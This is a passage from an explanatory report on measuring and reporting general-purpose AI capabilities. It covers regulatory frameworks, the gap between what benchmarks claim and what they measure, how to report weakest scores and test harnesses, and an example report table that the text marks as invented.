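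The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists learning new tasks and long-horizon planning separately among the capabilities that developers should consider as possible sources of systemic risk. Developers can follow the Code voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. It doesn't prescribe a particular test or passing score for either capability. If a developer reported only a single index, a regulator couldn't tell how well the system learns new tasks or how well it plans.

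In June 2025, the OECD published AI capability indicators for policymakers, with nine scales. Learning shares a scale with knowledge and memory, and planning has no scale of its own. Experts assign the levels. The ADeLe Team prefers to calculate a profile from models' answers, which lets researchers check whether the profile predicts anything. The team accepts that the OECD's approach is simpler and may suit policymakers.

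### How to report the results

A report should name the ability that a test measures, which may not be the one in the test's title. A description such as "worked out an unfamiliar rule from three examples" is much harder to misread than "reasoning: 88%". The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that the makers of 14 benchmarks claimed to measure with the abilities the questions required. The overlap was at most 40%, and for nine benchmarks it was zero. Their standard is strict, because a benchmark has to cover a wide range of difficulty to count as measuring an ability.

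The report should also show the weakest score next to any average. The lowest of several noisy scores will usually be too low. If a system's true score were 60 in each of ten areas and each measurement had a standard error of 5, we would expect the lowest result to be about 52. The tester should repeat the weakest test, preferably in another format, before calling that area a weakness.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect even very capable AI systems to fail at some tasks that people find obvious, so one silly mistake doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence. They add that an excellent result on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, doesn't show that it has broad abilities.

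A report should describe the harness along with the score, including what the system could remember and which tools it had. GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 would be confusing without this information. Tools can also change which ability a test measures. For example, Burnell and colleagues note that a history test taken with internet access measures how well a system searches rather than what it remembers. Similarly, a system that can call a conventional planning program may solve a planning test without doing the planning itself. If testers compare the system with people, the people should have the same tools.

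Finally, developers should test long tasks directly before claiming that a system can do them. Burnell and colleagues say that tests of separate abilities are no substitute for trying a system on the actual work it will do. Such trials are expensive, and a few successes don't prove much. A system that completed three month-long projects out of three could still have a true success rate as low as 37%. With ten out of ten, the corresponding figure is 74%. (These are 95% lower limits, and they assume that the projects are typical of the work the system will do.)

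For the manager, a developer's report might look like this, with invented scores:

| What the system did | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Worked out an unfamiliar rule from three examples | No tools | 88% |
| Used on later days what it had learned on the first | A page of notes | 31% |
| Planned 10 moves ahead with the rules given | No tools | 74% |
| Planned 50 moves ahead with the rules given | No tools | 42% |
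| Carried out a 50-step plan that somebody else had made | A page of notes | 70% |
| Completed projects that take a person a day | Notes and office software | 55% |
| Completed projects that take a person a month | – | Not tested |

The average of the six scores is 60%. The manager would learn much more from the 31% and from the last row.
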